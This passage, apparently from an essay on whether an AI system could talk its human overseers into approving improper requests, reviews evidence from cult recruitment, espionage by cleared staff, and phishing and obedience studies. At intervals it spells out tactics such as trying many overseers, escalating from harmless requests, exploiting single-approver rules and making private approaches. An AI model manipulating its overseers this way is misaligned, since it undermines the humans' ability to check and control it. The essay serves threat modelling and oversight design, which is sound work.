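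At the end of a weekend, the members invited guests to stay for a seven-day seminar. Guests could accept simply because they liked the people and were curious, without believing anything the group taught, and a longer stay gave the group more time to work on their beliefs. The New York Review of Books describes the case of Chris Edwards, a recruit at the church's camp in Boonville, California. He could write home only on cards decorated with clowns and puppies, and a member listened in when he telephoned. By the fourth week he was teaching newcomers, and barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group he was a full-time member.

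### How many joined

In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker found that 90 percent of the workshop guests she followed did not join the church. Later writers have quoted the book's figures in several versions. Wikipedia's article on the book also gives a figure for everyone who visited one of the church's centres, whether or not they went on to a workshop.

| Outcome | Share | Out of | Who gives the figure |
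|---|---|---|---|
| Did not join | 90 percent | Guests at London workshops in 1979 | Barker |
| Joined for more than a week | 10 percent | Guests at two-day workshops | Sexton |
| Joined for more than a week | 8 percent | Guests at overnight programmes in 1979 | A later retelling |
| Joined for more than a week | Fewer than 25 percent | Guests at two-day retreats | Wikipedia |
| Full-time members after one year | 5 percent | Guests at two-day retreats | Wikipedia |
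| Full-time members after two years | 4 percent | Guests at two-day workshops | Sexton |
| Still in the movement after two years | Fewer than 1 in 200 | Everyone who visited a centre at least once | Wikipedia |

Most of these figures are compatible. The 5 and 4 percent figures are for workshop guests at different times. The retelling that gives 8 percent also reports that 90 percent had no further involvement, so the other 2 percent may have come back but not joined for more than a week. "Fewer than 25 percent" is true of both 8 and 10 percent but makes recruitment sound more successful than it was.

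The last row differs because it starts from a much larger group. If 40 of 1,000 workshop guests were still members after two years, and they made up less than one in 200 of all visitors, there must have been more than 8,000 visitors, so most of them lost interest before any workshop began.

Galanter did a similar study of 104 potential converts in the United States at around the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. The agreement between two researchers in different countries is reassuring. But if about a tenth of the 104 joined, that was only about ten people, and a few more or fewer would have changed the rate considerably.

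### Is 4 percent a low rate?

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were not irresistible. Her critics accept the numbers but think she drew the wrong lesson. They point out that about 1 percent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered the call to come forward, and then went back to their families and jobs. The Unification Church got almost 4 percent to become full-time missionaries after a short workshop, which the critics consider remarkable. They add that no responsible person ever claimed that mind control works on everybody.

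The critics are right that the outcome matters, since a 4 percent response would be low for a free newspaper but alarmingly high for a request to give up one's career. Their comparison with Graham's audiences is weaker, because those audiences included many committed Christians who had no need to convert, whereas Barker's guests had already volunteered for a residential workshop. The 4 percent were also counted after two years in the movement, so their membership reflected further teaching and company, not just one weekend.

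Neither side can say how many of the 4 percent would have joined something similar without the workshop. Barker's control groups showed how members differed from other young people, but nobody assigned guests at random to attend or stay home. Barker thinks the church's religious teaching was a real attraction that outsiders often ignored.

The London results may also be a poor guide to recruitment in California. Langone (2005), a psychologist who has worked with critics of cults for decades, describes recruitment at Boonville as systematic and relatively effective, and reports that some English members thought the Americans were fanatics. The sociologist John Lofland had studied the American movement in the 1960s, when it often seemed to gain converts by accident. He thought that after 1972 it had built one of the most ingenious and effective conversion organisations ever devised. The rate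 at Boonville could therefore have been well above 4 percent, but nobody can say how far above without a count like Barker's.

### Leaving

Barker reports that most people who joined left of their own accord within two years. Using the rounded figures above, out of every 100 people who joined for more than a week, about 50 had left after one year and about 60 after two. The British sociologist James Beckford found faster turnover, with about 75 percent of British recruits leaving within a year. He may have counted people as recruits earlier, when more of them were still wavering.

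Barker once said on the radio that the movement had fewer than 150 members in Britain. Many indignant listeners complained to the station, and the chair of FAIR, an organisation for worried families, protested that he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, because many people who joined later left. Barker estimated that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at once, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s.

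Beckford interviewed 26 former members and found that they seldom left because they disagreed with the doctrine. More often, they left because they were exhausted, ate badly, resented leaders who lived better than they did, or could not stand the constant pressure to raise money. Many had suppressed their doubts for a long time and then left suddenly, after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. The church expelled a few for laziness or insubordination.

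Stuart Wright, another sociologist, interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God voluntarily, and compared them with 45 who had stayed. Some left after their isolation from the outside world broke down. Others had fallen in love with another member, which gave them someone to confide in and perhaps someone to leave with. Still others had noticed that the world was not changing as the leaders had promised.

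### Deprogramming

Many parents were unwilling to wait. *Deprogramming* (Shupe, 2005) traces the practice to 1971, when Ted Patrick, an aide to the governor of California, became convinced that the Children of God had put his son and nephew into a kind of trance. Patrick began abducting members of new religions and holding them in a locked room. He and his helpers argued with each member for days, attacking the group's leaders and the member's sincerity, until the member gave in or escaped. Others copied him, and some eventually charged more than $30,000.

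Deprogrammers believed they were undoing coercion, but they used more of it than the church did. Unlike the church's workshops, they held their targets in custody. In that respect deprogramming was closer to the Chinese prisons than anything at Camp K was, although it lasted days rather than years and tried to return people to families and beliefs they already knew.

Langone reports that his own study and one by the sociologist David Bromley both found that about 60 percent of deprogramming attempts ended with the member out of the group. Deprogrammers had claimed success rates of 75 to 85 percent. Langone printed his questionnaire in a newspaper that about 1,500 parents of cult members received, and 94 parents replied. They described 62 forced deprogrammings, which took eight and a half days on average. The member stayed out in 39 cases and went back in 23, although six of those 23 later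 left by themselves.

Deprogramming does not account for the whole 60 percent. A majority of recruits left within two years anyway, so many of those who were deprogrammed would soon have left without it. Bromley, who traced nearly 400 attempts to deprogram Unification Church members, likewise found that most successes involved people who had only just joined or were already starting to leave. Neither his study nor Langone's compared deprogrammed members with similar members who were not deprogrammed, so neither isolates the effect of deprogramming.

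In some of the apparent successes, the captive had only complied outwardly. Shupe says a captive could fairly easily pretend to renounce the group, wait for the guards to relax, and run back to it. Barker adds that those who returned were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents, whose intervention had made them less likely to leave voluntarily later.

The courts helped to end deprogramming. In 1995 a jury awarded Jason Scott, a member of a Pentecostal church, $875,000 in compensation and more than $3.5 million in punitive damages against the deprogrammers who had held him for almost a week and the organisation associated with them. By then deprogramming was already rare. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* says that it had virtually disappeared from North America since the early 1990s, and that voluntary exit counselling had replaced it. Exit counsellors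 give members information about their group and discuss it with them, and members are free to end the conversation. One small study that combined the two methods counted 10 successes in 15 cases, too few to tell whether confinement made any difference.

### Who speaks for the former members?

Wright's interviews fit Barker's warning that former members' accounts depend on how they left. He asked his 45 voluntary leavers how they felt about the experience. Two-thirds felt wiser for it, 9 percent felt duped or brainwashed, and 7 percent felt angry. He had found them through posters, newspaper advertisements and personal contacts, so these percentages may not hold for all leavers. Still, their accounts differ strikingly from those of kidnapped members, whose deprogrammers had spent days telling them they had been brainwashed.

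Langone compares two surveys that show how much the choice of sample matters. In the early 1980s Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed more than 400 former members of 48 groups. About 70 percent had gone through deprogramming, and 44 percent came from the Unification Church. In Langone's later survey, only 13 percent had gone through deprogramming and 5 percent came from the Unification Church. The average stay was 6.7 years, compared with 2.7 in the earlier survey. Langone thinks the earlier population of former members led many critics to treat the Unification Church as the model for all cults. Critics' views became more nuanced when later leavers told quite different stories.

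Some people who left the Unification Church by choice reported serious emotional problems afterward. *Cult-Induced Psychopathology* (Ash, 1985) cites Galanter's survey of former members, 71 percent of whom had clearly left voluntarily. Of the whole sample, 36 percent reported such problems, which lasted 3.8 years on average. The study can't separate harm done by the church from unhappiness that people had brought with them or the ordinary difficulty of starting again. But it is a reason not to treat a high departure rate as proof that a group was harmless.

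### The cost of leaving

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought both sides had spent too much time on recruitment. In a 1998 paper he proposed studying brainwashing through exit costs, meaning what a person would lose by leaving a group. He quoted a colleague, Stephen Kent, who considered brainwashing useful for "retaining members not for obtaining members". If Kent is right, the fact that 90 percent of guests went home is weak evidence about brainwashing, because those guests never experienced it.

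The Unification Church could become harder to leave the longer a member stayed. New members had little to lose except friendships a few weeks old. After several years, they might have no savings, no career and few friends outside, as well as a spouse and children in the movement. Doubts were also hard to discuss. Barker noticed that members saw outsiders as satanic and might feel obliged to report each other's doubts to the leaders, so she, as a researcher who belonged to neither side, became one of the few people they could talk to. According to Beckford, the movement more or less forgot members as soon as they left.

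Barker's figures fit this argument reasonably well. About half of those who joined left in the first year, but only around a fifth of the remainder left in the second. This would happen if members had more to lose by leaving the longer they stayed. It would also happen if the least committed left first, so that the people still there in the second year were the ones who liked it. The numbers are rounded and come from separate retellings, so the drop in the leaving rate may be smaller or larger than it looks.

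The children of members are a harder case for Zablocki. They had grown up in the movement and could lose their closest relationships by leaving, yet Barker reports that a large majority of the first cohort left. High exit costs evidently did not keep most of them in, although their parents, who had chosen the movement and built their adult lives in it, might have found it harder to leave.

### The dispute over brainwashing

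The academic dispute began over whether anything like thought reform could work without a prison. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members of various groups, argued that psychological coercion could replace physical coercion. She said the groups kept their members loyal through social and psychological pressures that narrowed their attention, limited their relationships and discouraged reasoning. The sociologist Richard Ofshe wrote with her in support of this position, and Zablocki later defended a version of it.

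Richardson replied that Singer and Ofshe attributed stronger effects to love and guilt than Schein and Lifton had found from chains and solitary confinement. The Chinese had mostly obtained compliance, so he found it odd to suppose that a weekend of singing could produce deep conversion. He also thought the theory suited too many people, because it let parents blame the church for their children's choices, former members excuse decisions they regretted, and deprogrammers justify kidnapping.

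His first objection is not decisive, because milder pressure can change beliefs more than heavy pressure does, as Kelman found in his study of seventh-graders and comic books. A guest at Camp K had no jailer to resent and could tell herself that she had stayed because she wanted to. The small size of the groups, which Richardson also stressed, is better evidence against the claim that any of their techniques was nearly irresistible.

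The psychologist Dick Anthony objected that the brainwashing theory left converts with no motives of their own, and so ignored why so many young people were interested in these religions. He also explained that the theory mattered in court because the American constitution protects freedom of religion, and opponents could argue that a convert who had never been able to think freely had no freedom to protect. At the time, parents were asking judges for legal custody of their adult children, and psychologists and sociologists were testifying on both sides.

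In the 1980s Singer chaired an American Psychological Association task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. Its members included Langone and Louis West, who had helped develop the theory of debility, dependency and dread from studies of Korean War prisoners. *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) criticised both cults and commercial self-improvement courses for using such techniques widely. The association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology rejected the report on 11 May 1987. The board wrote in its memorandum that the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach, but also that the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. The decision was a serious setback for Singer's side, but it did not rule out brainwashing.

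Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "mind control" means. Singer's defenders define it by the conditions a group creates, not by how many people succumb. They compare it to a fishing net, which is still a net if most of the fish swim through it. That definition is legitimate, but it makes the theory almost impossible to refute with a recruitment rate, and it doesn't help predict how many people will succumb.

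The two sides agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. Both accept that most guests refused to join, that many members left without help, and that groups differ a great deal. Both think the result depended on the person as well as the setting. Barker expected from the start that neither complete control nor completely free choice would explain joining, and Singer's defenders say that a controlling environment interacts with the recruit's character and circumstances. The two sides still disagree about how much the environment contributed, particularly for those who stayed, and how often it did lasting harm.

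Each side also had reasons to notice some facts more than others. Many supporters of the brainwashing theory had treated distressed former members or worked with their parents. Some sociologists had attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and Barker had defended attending them. In 1995 she admitted to the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion that she and her colleagues had been so appalled by deprogramming that they had sometimes withheld damaging information about the movements, because they knew deprogrammers would use it.

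## Vetted staff who became spies

American government staff with security clearances are a closer match for overseers of AI systems than prisoners or religious recruits are. Unlike guests at a Unification Church workshop, they have promised to resist people who try to win them over. Before the government lets someone see classified information, it looks into their foreign contacts, finances, drinking, drug use and past conduct. The employee then signs a commitment to protect secrets, has to report certain contacts with foreigners, and learns in training that foreign intelligence services may try to recruit them. Like an overseer, a cleared employee also goes home every evening and can tell a colleague about a suspicious approach.

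The fullest public record of those who broke the promise comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Pentagon founded it in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed the centre's database of 209 Americans. Courts had convicted most of espionage or a related offence. The rest had defected, died or otherwise avoided conviction, but the evidence against them was clear.

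Only 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began. Another 62 did not, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown. Many of the 62 were accomplices of someone with access, and some sold what they remembered from an earlier job. The database also includes people who leaked to journalists or illegally exported military technology.

### Who made the first move

Herbig's figures show how 207 of the 209 became spies. Of these, 120 (58 percent) volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 (28 percent), and friends or relatives recruited 30 (14 percent), with friends accounting for 22 and relatives for eight. Volunteers made up 51 percent of those who began before 1980, 64 percent in the 1980s and 59 percent after that. The 1980s peak came from a wave of young servicemen who tried to sell secrets, usually without success.

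Foreign intelligence services start few espionage cases, according to Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, because they have to search in secret for one of the very few cleared Americans willing to betray their country. An American who wants to sell secrets can approach an embassy. Heuer estimates that about 75 percent of the cleared people arrested over a 20-year period had either volunteered to spy or joined a close friend who had.

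A newer PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* by Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), covers 83 people who removed Defense Department material and were arrested between late 1985 and 2017. Of these, 47 volunteered and 24 were recruited, a balance similar to the earlier study's, although many of the same people appear in both. More recent European figures are harder to compare. Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* describes a Swedish study of 70 espionage cases from 2008 to 2024. The most common method in those cases requires no clearance: taking photographs, for example of parliament buildings or shipments of military equipment.

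In more than half of the American cases, the spies volunteered, so no foreign service had to persuade them. Recruits were more successful, however. In the 148 cases up to 1998 covered by Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, the authorities caught almost 40 percent of volunteers before they had passed anything on, but only 7 percent of recruits. A recruiter can choose a suitable person and coach them, whereas a volunteer often walks into surveillance. The recruiter may also be a colleague or relative, as when Walker recruited his best friend, his brother and his son. An overseer whom an AI system had won over could likewise recruit a colleague, which would weaken any rule that relies on two people checking each other.

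### About one in three million a year

To turn these counts into a rate, we need to know how many people held clearances. *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives 4.2 million for 2015, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) gives 4.2 million for 2019, of whom 2.9 million had access to secrets.

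Herbig lists 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015. That is 1.4 new spies a year among 4.2 million cleared people, or about one in three million each year. If we count only people with actual access, it is about one in two million. The rate was higher in the 1980s, when fifty cleared people began spying. That would be one in 840,000 a year if the number of clearances was the same. The number of clearances may have been higher, since an earlier notice from the federation, *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, says that some Cold War totals could have exceeded the 4.9 million of 2012.

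At the recent rate, someone who held a clearance for 30 years would have about one chance in 100,000 of becoming a known spy. Taylor and Snow likewise put the share of people with access who ever commit treason at less than 0.001 percent. Even fewer are successfully recruited by a foreign service. Herbig counts 16 such recruits since 1990, or about one cleared person in seven million a year even if all of them held clearances.

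These rates are lower bounds because they leave out spies who haven't been caught or whose cases remain secret. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several American agencies, in 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, stopped passing documents to Israel in 1985, and the FBI arrested him in 2008. Some people who began spying around 2010 may therefore still be missing from the count. Nobody knows how many spies remain undiscovered, but if there were nine for every known one, the annual rate would be about one in 300,000.

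We also can't tell from these figures how likely an approach is to succeed, because an employee who turns down a foreign agent and reports it usually leaves no public trace. If foreign services approached only 100 people to get their 57 known recruits, they succeeded more than half the time, but if they approached 10,000, they succeeded about once in 175 attempts. Most cleared employees have probably never been approached, so their loyalty is little evidence of how they would respond. An AI system seeking an improper approval could try every overseer it worked with, any number of times.

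### Motives

PERSEREC's coders worked out each person's motives from court records, news reports and books, and often recorded more than one. The percentages below are shares of people, calculated from Herbig's counts.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60 | 78 | 55 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 25 | 24 | 45 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 25 | 30 | 30 |
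| Pleasing a friend, relative or handler | 9 | 16 | 33 |
| Recognition | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Thrills | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Coercion | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Money remained the most common motive, but its share fell as loyalty and personal relationships became more common. This is partly because prosecutors since 1990 have charged more leakers and unregistered foreign agents, who often act for a cause. Herbig also points to easier travel and communication, which help people keep up ties abroad. Coercion was already rare among spies who began in the 1980s. Its two most common forms largely disappeared in the 1990s, because the Soviet bloc could no longer threaten relatives in Eastern Europe and growing acceptance of homosexuality made blackmail over it less effective.

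The wish to please someone usually accompanied another motive, and was the sole or main one for only 10 percent of those who began spying after 1989. A wish for money could also reflect another motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who became rich by spying for Moscow, later said that he had wanted the money as proof that he "was not a failure". Jaros and colleagues found little sign of financial trouble among their 83 cases, so checking employees for debt would have missed many of those who spied for money.

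### Gregg Bergersen's new friend

Gregg Bergersen was a Navy veteran who worked at the Pentagon agency that oversees arms sales to other countries. At a party in 2006 he met Tai-Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman from New Orleans who was secretly collecting information for a contact in the Chinese government. Bergersen was thinking about retiring and hoped to become a well-paid consultant. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there.

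According to Herbig, Kuo first asked to see unclassified reports and plans from Bergersen's office, then restricted documents, and eventually classified ones. Kuo said they were going to Taiwan, which buys American weapons, so Bergersen did not realise that he was helping China, but he knew he was breaking the law. A hidden FBI camera in a rental car filmed him saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a report. Kuo promised that he would only take notes, and tucked a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. He then copied out long passages in a restaurant while Bergersen waited in the car.

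The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, about two years after the party. Herbig mentions no colleague who had noticed anything. Agents had found Kuo's name in the address book of a suspected Chinese spy in California, and following Kuo led them to Bergersen.

Kuo had been more patient with James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer from his country club. From 1997 he paid Fondren $800 to $1,500 each for opinion papers on Asia, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong. Fondren returned to government work in 2001, regained his Top Secret clearance, and included secrets in some of his later papers. By then he had been writing for the same client for about four years, and refusing would have meant ending a comfortable arrangement with a friend. An AI system could easily begin with harmless requests to an overseer and work up from there.

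Herbig lists money as Bergersen's first motive, followed by his friendship with Kuo and the hope of a better career. Bergersen denied that money was his motive and blamed drink and gambling. The case of Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, involved no reported payment. In 2011 he fell in love with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, who asked for advice and sources for her research. He started taking classified documents home to review before he answered her, and eventually told her about nuclear war plans and missile defences. His clearance required him to disclose the relationship, so he changed her name on the forms to a man's. Prosecutors never charged the student, and it is not publicly known whether she was working for anyone.

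Jaros and colleagues found that someone had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in 32 of their 83 cases, and had reported it in 23 of those. Twenty-one of the 83 had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance what they were doing.

### Talked into it?

Neither PERSEREC study has a category for people who changed their minds because a recruiter had the better argument. Any such people would probably be among the ideological spies, but some of those held their beliefs before they got a clearance. Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn were disillusioned with American politics and had travelled illegally to Cuba. A Cuban official recruited them and told Kendall to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets, which he eventually found at the State Department. Ana Montes was a graduate student when Velazquez befriended and recruited her for Cuba. She became the Defense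 Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and told the court that she felt "morally obligated" to help the island. Myers and Montes were already committed sympathisers when they passed vetting, so the Cubans did not have to convert a loyal employee.

Such cases are unusual. Jaros and colleagues found evidence that only nine of the 83 people they studied had taken or kept a job in order to remove material from it. Most of the others apparently became willing after they were hired, so screening before hiring could not have caught them. For 20 people, trouble at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision. A recruiter can exploit this resentment, but it can also lead an employee to approach an embassy without being recruited.

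Fischer's breakdown suggests that personal ties mattered most when the recruiter was a real friend or relative. The wish to please was a recorded motive for 15 of the 25 people recruited that way, but for only one of the 30 recruited by a foreign service. Among those 30, money was a motive for 16, ideology for nine, coercion for six and resentment for five. The coders may have missed some of the attachment between spies and their handlers, which can keep someone spying for years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years, called his handlers "my dear friends" and sent them anxious letters when he hadn't heard from them.

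On this evidence, outsiders seldom persuaded vetted employees to spy unless the employees already wanted money, had a grievance or sympathised with the other side. That is encouraging for anyone choosing overseers, but the recruiters had a harder task than an AI system might have. They needed someone who would knowingly commit a serious crime. Even Bergersen, who was wrong about which country he was helping, knew he was committing one. An AI system may need only a signature that the overseer is authorised to give, and she could give it without meaning to betray anyone.

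## Phone calls and emails that ask staff to break a rule

Very few people with a clearance ever spy, and those who do know they are betraying someone. Far more people will skip a step in a procedure when someone who seems entitled to ask says it is urgent. Security specialists use the term social engineering for deceiving or pressuring a person into breaking a security rule. Employers often test their own staff for this, and the results show how many people received the request and did not comply, a count missing from the record of espionage.

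### The doctor on the telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling reported the best-known experiment of this kind, a test of 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital in the United States. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man who called himself Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses had met, telephoned each nurse and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug named Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medicine on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. The pills contained only sugar, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient got one.

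Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the overdose. Only one of the 22 questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. The second group was mostly students and had no impatient doctor on the phone, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how far nurses misjudge themselves. But an employer who asks overseers whether they would approve an improper request should not put much weight on the answer.

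In interviews afterward, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Someone reviewing an AI system's work could make either mistake. She may miss the important line because she is tired or, even if she is careful, see it and assume that the system has information she lacks. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and got very annoyed when anyone refused. People on the wards broke the rule against telephone orders so often that another violation did not serve as a warning.

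Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with 18 nurses, but their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew. The drug was Valium, which the nurses also knew, and they were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 got ready to give the overdose. Both samples are tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between their results. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 77 to 100 percent for Hofling's conditions and from about 1 to 35 percent for Rank and Jacobson's.

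Three things changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The doctor's name is the least likely to have mattered, since a familiar name should have made the order more convincing. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 740 volunteers, 43.6 percent continued to the maximum shock. Eight factors affected how many did so, including the experimenter's legitimacy and pressure from other people to disobey.

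The remaining differences are that the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient doesn't have to take the doctor's word that the dose is safe, and one who can consult a colleague gets an opinion from someone the caller hasn't been rushing. An overseer who doesn't fully understand a change and has nobody to ask before the deadline is in much the same position as Hofling's nurses.

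Having colleagues nearby does not always help, though. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 hospital teams practised resuscitating a child. During the exercise, a senior doctor who was working with the researchers ordered the wrong drug, and half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to obey when their members were poor at challenging each other and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically.

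*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) put trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics beside an actor playing a senior doctor, who kept trying and failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while its condition became dangerous. The students had practised speaking up for a patient's safety about two weeks earlier, but 21 of the 59 never challenged him directly. Questions and suggestions did not count as challenges, so some of the 21 may have hinted that something was wrong. The researchers had asked some students to write beforehand about how silence can harm a patient, but this made no significant difference.

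In both simulations the senior doctor was in the room and the others were working under him. In Rank and Jacobson's study the doctor was on the telephone, and the nurses could consult people he was not supervising. That may be why colleagues seem to have helped more in that study.

### What a phishing test measures

A phishing email pretends to come from a trusted sender, such as the IT department or a delivery company, to get the reader to do something unsafe. Many employers measure the danger with red-team tests, which are authorised mock attacks. They send staff a harmless imitation and record how many click on the link. Some also record how many then do something dangerous, such as typing a password into the fake website, and how many report the email to the security team.

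In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance, transport and IT services company from July 2019 to October 2020. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran phishing exercises. During the study, the company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails at random times, such as a request to check their password or a note about a parcel. Recipients clicked on 5.7 percent of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.1 percent.

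These rates are per email, and the rates per employee were higher. Over the 15 months, 32 percent of employees clicked at least once and 25 percent took at least one dangerous action. Those who spent all day in a single specialised program, such as sales software in a shop, were more likely to be fooled than those who rarely used a computer. Lain and colleagues thought their results would apply to other large and varied companies, but were unsure about firms full of software engineers, where many overseers of AI systems work.

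*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found more clicking at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The study covered 19,789 employees, who each received one imitation phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. Just under 10 percent clicked in the first month. By the eighth, 56 percent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

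The subject of the email made a large difference. An email about an Outlook password caught 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy caught 30.8 percent. A low click rate may therefore mean only that the tester chose a dull subject. An attacker who could see the results would soon switch to the subjects that caught the most people.

Even when each employee has only a modest chance of clicking, someone in a large workforce almost certainly will. The table below, calculated from the click rates in the two studies, gives the percent chance that at least one person clicks if everyone receives the same email and decides independently.

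| Email | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook password (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 | 17 | 60 | 84 |
| Average email (Lain and colleagues) | 5.7 | 44 | 95 | Over 99 |
| Vacation policy (Ho and colleagues) | 30.8 | 97 | Over 99 | Over 99 |

People in the same office do not really decide independently, because one of them may warn the others. Repeated emails to the same people also add less risk than a simple calculation suggests. If every employee in the Zurich study had been equally likely to click each time, eight emails would have caught 37 percent of them. The actual figure was 32 percent, partly because some people clicked repeatedly. But an attacker still has a large advantage wherever one person's mistake is enough, so a team of 50 overseers who can each approve a request alone would be much easier to get past than any one of them.

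Sending the same email to many people also helps the defenders, if staff report it. The Zurich participants reported 11,035 of the imitation emails, about 9 percent, and did not tire of reporting over the 15 months. About a tenth of the reports came within five minutes of the email arriving, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent phishing emails to 100 people in a company, between eight and 25 of them would report it, very probably including one in the first five minutes. The security team could then block the email for everyone else. If an AI system approached one overseer in a private conversation, nobody else would be able to report it.

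### The small effect of training

Most large employers train their staff to resist phishing, and a multibillion-dollar industry sells them the courses. In the usual format, anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email immediately sees a page explaining the warning signs they missed. The theory is that people learn best just after making a mistake.

UC San Diego Health tested this by randomly assigning its employees to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the 29-point gap between the password email and the vacation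 email.

The employees also had to take a yearly security course, much of it about social engineering. Ho and colleagues found that people who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to take it again.

One reason for the weak results is that few employees studied the material. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking than those who saw one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises, but finishing a plain page of advice brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise did teach something.

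In the Zurich study, training seems to have backfired. Employees assigned to receive it clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for those who never saw the training page. Lain and colleagues sent 1,000 employees a questionnaire to find out why, and 151 completed it. Of those who remembered the page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. The training was voluntary, so compulsory training might have worked better.

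A later study by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), looked at which parts of such training work. According to Ho and colleagues, it found small improvements, but people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. The benefit may come mostly from the reminder that phishing exists.

Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reports a much better result. Over 12 months, more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations received continuous training and over 13,000 imitation phishing emails, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. This fall is hard to interpret because the rate also depends on the subject of the email. At UC San Diego Health, changing the subject could have cut the rate by far more than half even if nobody had learned anything. Isolating the effect of training requires a comparison with untrained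 people who receive the same emails.

The same problem makes training companies' figures unreliable. Lain and colleagues point out that these companies claim their customers improve but do not publish results from controlled experiments. A company that both sells the training and writes the test emails can also make its customers appear to improve by making the emails easier to spot, even unintentionally.

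Warnings on the emails worked better than training. The company in the Zurich study marked some of its imitation emails with a banner saying that they looked suspicious. Employees who never saw a banner clicked 3,964 times. A group of the same size that saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times, and a third group that saw a longer banner giving reasons clicked 1,289 times. The difference between the short and long banners was not statistically significant. Real banners might be less effective, because the company added these only to its own test emails, and some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test.

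### Careless clicks and considered decisions

Most phishing tests measure carelessness. Ho and colleagues counted every click as a failure, but someone may click out of curiosity, or while walking between meetings, and then close the page. Lain and colleagues did record what people did after clicking, but the company in their study did not check whether the passwords they entered were real, so some people who seemed fooled may have entered fake ones.

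The tests also leave out the kind of pressure that Hofling used, an improper request from someone in authority. The closest of the imitation emails planned by the company in the Zurich study was probably a "CEO fraud" message, in which the attacker poses as a senior executive. The company cancelled that email after it caused internal confusion, so there is no result for it.

The figures are therefore most relevant to an overseer who approves dozens of requests a day after a glance at each. Some jobs are like this, and half of Hofling's compliant nurses had not read the label properly either. The figures are much weaker evidence about an overseer who stops to think, asks questions and then has to be persuaded.

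### AI in the scammer's place

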